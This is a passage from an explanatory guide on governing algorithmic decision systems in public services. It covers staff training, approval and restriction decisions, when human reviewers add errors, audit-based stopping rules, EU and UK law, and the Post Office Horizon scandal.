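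| Limit | Likely error | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| The score leaves out the new report. | Too low if the report describes serious harm. | Never use a low score as a reason to dismiss such a report. |
| The score leaves out parents' criminal records. | Could be too high or too low. | Consider arrests separately. Don't assume that the score reflects them. |
| The score depends on past records. | Unknown for families with only old entries. | Take a high score seriously until the county has checked outcomes for such families. |
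| Some reports that arrive after 5 pm have no score. | None. | Decide without a score. Don't guess what it would have been. |

The last row is there because teams did speculate about the missing scores.

Training should then let staff practise on past cases. If the system is wrong more often in these cases than in normal use, the trainer should say so, or trainees may think it is worse than it is. In the experiment by Behzad and colleagues, the AI was wrong on two of the ten practice cases, the same rate as in the main task. Staff can keep learning once the system is in use. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, studied a way for users to assess an AI's decisions that borrows from the after-action review, a structured discussion of what people expected, what happened and why.

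A final test on new cases can measure how often each trainee takes over when the system is likely to be wrong (r in the claims example) and when it is likely to be right (c). An officer who takes over 90 percent of the rare claims and 5 percent of the common ones would score 91 percent with the system, close to the maximum of 92. If c is high, the officer needs more practice with cases the system handles well, and another list of its failures could make things worse. After an update, staff should take the test again, with cases that the new version gets wrong and the old one got right.

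## Approving, restricting and withdrawing a system

Once an organisation has tested a system and prepared its staff, a manager must decide whether to use it. The manager can approve it as proposed, approve it for a narrower use, send it back for more evidence, or refuse it. Suppose an English council receives 10,000 applications a year for a local tax discount for low-income households. A vendor offers a model that reads applicants' payslips and bank statements and decides who qualifies. Caseworkers currently make these decisions and get about 5 percent wrong, or 500 a year.

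### What each decision requires

Before approving the model as proposed, the manager needs evidence for the whole claim in its Validity Case. This evidence must come from a test on the council's own past applications, with separate results for different kinds of applicant, then a silent trial and a comparison with the caseworkers. Someone must also have the authority to switch the model off, and the council must keep enough caseworkers to take over if that happens.

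The vendor's first submission is inadequate because its tests included only 30 people with irregular incomes, such as the self-employed. The model got all 30 right, but its true error rate for this group could still be almost 10 percent. The manager sends the proposal back and states what result would be good enough. If the council can accept an error rate of 2 percent, it needs about 150 such cases without an error, or a larger sample with very few errors. The council should not use the model in the meantime, because staff and budgets soon adapt to a temporary system.

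The council then runs the model on last year's applications and finds 400 errors. Among 8,000 applicants with steady wages there are 160, or 2 percent. Among 2,000 with irregular incomes there are 240, or 12 percent. The model is better than the caseworkers overall but much worse on the second group. If caseworkers get 5 percent wrong in both groups, using the model only for steady wages leaves

160 + 0.05 × 2,000 = 260 errors

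That is a good case for narrower approval. Narrower approval only works if the excluded applications are identified before the model decides them, so the software should send them to a caseworker automatically instead of relying on staff to remember the rule. The manager can also restrict which decisions the model may make. The council might let it grant discounts but leave every refusal to a caseworker, because a poor household loses money when it is wrongly refused, whereas the council bears the loss from a wrong award.

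A manager should refuse a system when no evidence the council could realistically collect would justify using it. More testing, for example, could not have turned Robodebt's yearly averages into records of fortnightly earnings. A manager should also refuse a system that has no lawful basis, or one whose mistakes nobody could put right afterwards. But refusing would leave the council with its 500 errors a year.

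### When a vendor will not disclose

Vendors often treat their training data and the workings of their models as trade secrets. A manager can often do without these, but needs to be told about test results, known failures and updates. *Article 13* of the EU's AI Act is a useful checklist even where the Act doesn't apply. It covers the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used, circumstances that could reduce its accuracy, and changes the developer has already planned. Where appropriate, it also covers the input data and the results for particular groups of people.

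If the vendor has no such results or won't share them, the council can produce its own by running past applications through the model. It should withhold the correct answers so that the vendor can't adjust the model to fit them. If the vendor won't allow this test, the manager can sensibly either reject the model or limit it to uses where staff check every output against the original documents. In the second case, the manager should count the cost of the checking before deciding whether the model is worth buying.

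Christian Debes, who heads data analytics and AI at the company SPRYFOX, takes a stricter view in Help Net Security's *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?*. He considers it a warning sign when a vendor can't explain in plain language how its model reaches decisions, and he says trusting the vendor is no defence when the system fails. He asks buyers to know at least what data the model learned from and where it does badly, which any vendor should be able to describe. Requiring a full explanation of a large model's computation would rule out every vendor, because none can give one.

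The contract may decide who pays for mistakes. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability for AI under English law, according to Mondaq's *AI Liability*. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to identify risks. The council should therefore negotiate before it signs. It needs permission to test the model, notice of every update and time to check it, help explaining individual decisions, and a guarantee that a court or regulator can examine the model.

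### When a human reviewer adds errors

The manager could instead approve the model for all 10,000 applications and have a caseworker review each output. This looks like the cautious choice. Suppose the reviewers catch 30 percent of the model's 400 errors but also overturn 2 percent of its 9,600 correct outputs:

errors corrected = 0.30 × 400 = 120

errors added = 0.02 × 9,600 = 192

errors left = 400 − 120 + 192 = 472

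The council would pay people to read 10,000 files and end up with 72 more mistakes. The reviewers are not especially careless. They accept 98 percent of correct outputs, but there are 24 correct outputs for every wrong one, so small lapses add up. If c is the share of errors they catch and f is the share of correct outputs they overturn, review reduces errors only when

c / f > correct outputs / wrong outputs

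Here the right-hand side is 24, so reviewers who overturn 2 percent of correct outputs must catch more than 48 percent of the errors to reduce the total number of errors. Review becomes harder to justify as a system improves. If the model had made 1,000 errors instead of 400, the right-hand side would be 9, and the same reviewers would have helped, correcting 300 errors and adding 180.

By the same arithmetic, reviewers would reduce errors only on the applications with irregular incomes. They would correct 72 errors and add about 35 on those 2,000 applications, but correct 48 and add about 157 on the 8,000 with steady wages. Reviewing only the irregular-income group would leave about 363 errors in total. Having caseworkers decide that group from the start would be better still, leaving 260.

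Real reviewers vary widely in how much they reduce or increase errors. At the rates Senoner and colleagues measured for factory workers with heat maps, the council's 400 errors would fall to about 147. At the rates for radiologists with heat maps, who overruled far more correct predictions, the errors would rise to about 1,900. Neither pair of rates would apply exactly to tax discounts, but they show that the council can infer little about the final number of errors just from having a reviewer.

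In-Mind suggests reasons why people overrule accurate systems. They want to contribute something, particularly when they are responsible for the decision, and simply approving outputs feels wrong. They also underestimate the system, even after seeing its accuracy figures, and trust human judgement more. Telling reviewers to take their role seriously could therefore increase f as well as c.

But counting every error equally can mislead. If most of the 120 corrected errors were refusals of poor households, and most of the 192 new ones were small overpayments, the council might reasonably prefer 472 errors to 400. The manager should count wrong refusals and wrong awards separately and decide how to weigh them before seeing the results.

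### Measuring both rates before launch

The council can test reviewers the same way it tests the model. It gives them past applications for which it has established the right answers, along with the model's outputs, including some it knows are wrong. It doesn't tell the reviewers which ones. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

Ordinary cases contain too few errors for this. A batch of 500 applications would have about 20, and a reviewer who caught six of them might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 10 to 50 percent. With 200 seeded errors, of which reviewers catch 60, the approximate 95 percent interval is much narrower:

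30 ± 1.96 × √(30 × 70 / 200) ≈ 30 ± 6 percentage points

The test also needs about 1,000 correct outputs. If reviewers overturn 20 of these, the interval for f, the share of correct outputs they overturn, is roughly 1 to 3 percent. The council will apply that rate to thousands of correct outputs, so small differences in f matter and the council may need a larger sample.

The seeded errors should be mistakes the model made in testing, since invented ones may be easier to notice. Reviewers should have the same documents and the same few minutes per case as they will have later. In a batch of 200 errors and 1,000 correct outputs, one output in six is wrong, compared with one in 25 in normal work. Seeing that many errors may make reviewers more vigilant or more willing to overrule the model. To check for this, the council can run a second, longer test during the silent trial, with errors mixed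 in at about the normal rate. Staff should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones.

Asking reviewers whether they can spot errors is no substitute for testing them. In *Human control redressed* (2023), Kandul, Micheli and colleagues had 119 students play a spaceship-landing game. The students then watched the first half to three-quarters of recorded landings by a person and by an AI, and predicted whether each would succeed. When they knew who was flying, they correctly predicted 65.9 percent of the person's failures but only 54.2 percent of the AI's, where guessing would give 50 percent. They did not notice that they were worse at predicting the AI, which flew in an unfamiliar way, often coming down outside the landing area and then sliding across the ground into it. Experienced caseworkers may do better with tax forms than these novices did with a game, but their confidence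 is weak evidence that they do.

### Green's critique of human oversight

In a 2022 article, Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, because they defer to wrong outputs and overrule right ones. Green also concluded that the policies give agencies a reason to adopt faulty algorithms, and that they shift blame from the people who chose the algorithm to the front-line worker who reviews it.

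Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and get public approval for both before it begins.

Santoro (2026) goes further, arguing in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that many bad outcomes occur when systems work exactly as their designers intended. If officials chose the wrong objective, a reviewer at the end of the process can see the effects but cannot change the cause. The council's reviewers might correctly confirm that each refusal follows the model's definition of income, even if that definition wrongly includes a carer's expenses.

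A defender of human review can accept most of this and still want to keep the reviewer. The calculation above shows when review reduces errors, and the factory workers would have met that condition easily. Reviewers can also listen to applicants, which an accuracy test can't measure. An applicant may know that a payment on a bank statement was a loan from a sister, and somebody has to be able to hear that and change the decision.

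This defence requires more than naming a reviewer. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, proposes three tests for human involvement: controllability, authority and contestability. The reviewer needs both permission and the practical power to act on an independent judgement in the time available. A caseworker who has 90 seconds per file and whose supervisor questions every change would not pass. Crick, a British government adviser writing in a personal capacity, also wants organisations to provide evidence for claims that their oversight is meaningful.

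Green's demand for evidence is therefore persuasive, and the two rates are a practical way to meet it. Public approval is a harder condition to apply. It makes sense for a child welfare agency or a police force, but a small firm buying hiring software has no obvious public to ask. The old procedures rarely needed public approval, so an agency that required it only for algorithms could end up keeping a worse process.

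### Monitoring and stopping rules

After approval, the council needs to find out whether the model still works as well as it did in testing. The software records reviewers' decisions automatically, but how often they overturn the model's outputs is not a reliable measure of its error rate. The reviewers in the first calculation would overturn 312 outputs out of 10,000. That is 3.1 percent, close to the model's 4 percent error rate, but only 120 of those changes, or 38 percent, would be correct. A very low override rate is also ambiguous, since it could reflect a good model or reviewers who have stopped reading. The council has to check a sample of the changes and of the outputs that nobody changed.

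Complaints reveal problems that the records don't, such as the model misreading one bank's statements. But they miss many others, because people who wrongly receive a discount rarely complain, and people who don't know why they lost one may not realise they can. Correcting a single case can also leave the fault in place, as when Arkansas corrected one woman's hours of care but not the software. When an appeal succeeds, the council should therefore look for other applications with the same fault.

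Some predictions can't be checked quickly. It takes at least a year to judge a hiring model that predicts whether people will stay a year, and two years to judge a child welfare score. Until then, the deployer can watch for distribution shift in the inputs. If the share of applicants with several jobs doubles, or a payroll company redesigns its payslips, the old test results may no longer apply, even though nobody has yet seen a wrong decision.

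The council needs to test each update before switching to it, but may not know that the software has changed. Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar* warns that suppliers' updates can add AI functions overnight to software that staff already use, including ordinary web browsers.

A stopping rule fixes in advance what result will suspend the system. Without one, people who have invested in the system have to decide whether each bad result justifies suspending it. Suppose the council approved the model for applicants with steady wages at an error rate of 2 percent. Each quarter, a caseworker who can't see the model's answers decides 300 randomly chosen applications again. The council expects about six errors and agrees to suspend the model if it finds 12 or more.

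If the error rate is still 2 percent, chance alone would trigger this rule in about 2 percent of quarters, or less than once in ten years. If the rate has risen to 5 percent, a single quarter's audit would trigger it about four times out of five. A lower threshold would detect smaller changes but stop the model more often when its error rate has not risen. The council can calculate these figures for several thresholds and choose one before anybody knows the audit results.

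Some events should stop the model the first time they happen, such as a decision based on another person's bank statement. Debes advises treating a confident wrong answer as a serious incident and checking similar inputs to find out whether the error is isolated. The approval should also lapse if nobody has carried out the audit, because a lack of results is not evidence that the model works well.

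Suspending a model only works if there is another way to make the decisions, which Arkansas lacked when a judge barred its home-care algorithm. The council should settle beforehand who will decide applications during a suspension and how long applicants may have to wait. It should also give the power to stop the model to someone whose budget doesn't depend on the money the model saves.

### Reopening past decisions

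Stopping a faulty system does not help the people it has already harmed. To find them, the council needs a record of each application's inputs, the model version, its output, any change a reviewer made, and the final decision. If the council discovers in June that a March update counted loans as income, it can rerun every application since the update on a corrected version and list the refusals whose outcome changes.

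The council should then contact those people itself, pay what it owes them, and pause any attempt to collect money from them. If it waits for appeals, it will mostly help applicants who understand the process and have kept their documents. It also has to keep the records long enough. The AI Act will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but six months would be far too short for a score that predicts events two years ahead.

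### What EU law requires

The AI Act's main duties for deployers do not apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The new dates depend on whether a system falls under Annex III of the Act, which lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, or Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices and lifts.

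| Provision | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Information that developers must give deployers | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 14 | Human oversight | Same dates as Article 13 |
| Article 26 | Duties of deployers | Same dates as Article 13 |
| Article 86 | A person's right to an explanation | 2 August 2026, though its present effect is uncertain |

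Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, so a further delay in the standards will not postpone the duties again. Systems on the market before those dates come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

Article 13 will give deployers a legal claim to the information on the checklist above. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act, by focusing on developers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of that bias. Their point about context particularly applies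 to deployers, who decide how many files a reviewer gets in an hour. A reviewer who is aware of automation bias also does not necessarily catch more errors.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and choose overseers who have the competence, training, authority and support they need. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the developer and the authorities. It must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make a decision about them. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a facial recognition search of recorded images, a rule that bears on cases like the arrest of Angela Lipps.

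One duty already applies to deployers, who since February 2025 have had to take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI. The July amendment softened this duty, so deployers must now support the development of "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people significantly harmed by a deployer's decision based on the output of an Annex III system can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to most Annex III systems. The amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not this article. One could argue that the right already covers every use on the Annex III list, or that it has no practical effect until December 2027 because no system is legally high-risk before then. A cautious deployer would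 prepare to answer such requests now. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a similar right for automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A counterfactual explanation, which tells the customer how different data would have changed the result, might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

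If the company claims that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests. Any lender that sends customers attributions without checking them against the model should also worry about the words "actually applied". A lender may still have these duties if an employee signs the decision, because the court ruled in the earlier *SCHUFA* case (2023) that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

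### UK safeguards and the duty to inquire

Britain has loosened its rules on automated decisions but added safeguards. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has given people four rights when an organisation uses their personal data to make a significant decision solely by automated means: to get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The council would therefore have to offer all four to applicants whose discounts the model alone decided.

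These safeguards don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement. An organisation could try to avoid them by adding a human reviewer, who might also introduce errors. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, quoted by Crick, objects that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form their own view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

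The data protection regulator has also set out expectations for employers, including regular testing, monthly reviews for bias, and telling candidates how to challenge a decision, according to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026). The regulator's fuller guidance was still a draft in May 2026.

When an official makes the final decision with help from a system, older principles of public law may fill the gap. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) relies on the *Tameside* case of 1976. The education secretary had ordered a council to go ahead with replacing its grammar schools because he doubted that it could select pupils for them in time if teachers refused to cooperate. He had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers, and he lost the case. Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question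 and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

Huq argues that this duty extends to the reliability of an AI system. If an official relies heavily on a recommendation, whether the system suits the task may matter as much as the facts of the application. On this view, a caseworker who reads the applicant's file carefully has not inquired enough if nobody at the council knows how often the model is wrong. How much inquiry is reasonable would depend on the statute and how far the official relies on the output.

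This argument is not settled law, and existing cases limit how far it could go. Public authorities have wide freedom to choose what inquiries to make. A court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, so a claimant must show more than that another test would have been sensible. A council that had never tested its model might lose under that standard, but one that had tested it on too few self-employed applicants would probably win.

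Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, questions whether that standard is demanding enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer scrutiny where important rights are at risk. Huq thinks the standard is adequate because what counts as essential information already depends on the circumstances. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* also applies *Tameside* to AI, and warns that authorities may struggle to defend decisions if they can't explain the source or quality of key inputs.

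### US federal rules

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum, M-25-21, on federal agencies' use of AI. It calls a system "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who operate them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency that can't see a vendor's model or data must test the system another way, for example by submitting queries and observing the outputs.

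The memorandum required agencies to stop using any system that did not comply within a year, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver. It does not bind private companies or state agencies, so it would not have covered the police in Fargo or the home-care programme in Arkansas.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post office branches of offences such as theft and false accounting. The evidence came from Horizon, accounting software made by Fujitsu, which showed money missing from their branches, although much of it was not actually missing. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself.

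English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Before 2000, a statute required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed it after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that the requirement was burdensome and that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by data-entry mistakes. Without the statute, the old presumption that machines work properly applied to computers too.

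In theory a defendant only has to raise a real doubt about the system, and the prosecution must then prove that it was reliable. In practice the branch managers could see their own shortfalls but not the records of known faults, which Fujitsu and the Post Office held. Managers who said the computer must be wrong therefore had no evidence to support them. The Post Office told many of them that nobody else was having such problems.

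A High Court judge found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, ruling that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems it knew about. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute, and the Scottish Parliament passed a similar law.

Despite this, the presumption was still the law when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming it between January and April 2025. Anyone planning to use computer records in an English court should check whether it has changed since. Critics want the side relying on a record to produce the system's error logs, audit reports and history of changes. Producing these could be a waste of effort for a simple record, such as the time on a text message. But for a disputed debt or a criminal charge, a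 deployer that has monitored its system properly should already have them, including any that help the other side.
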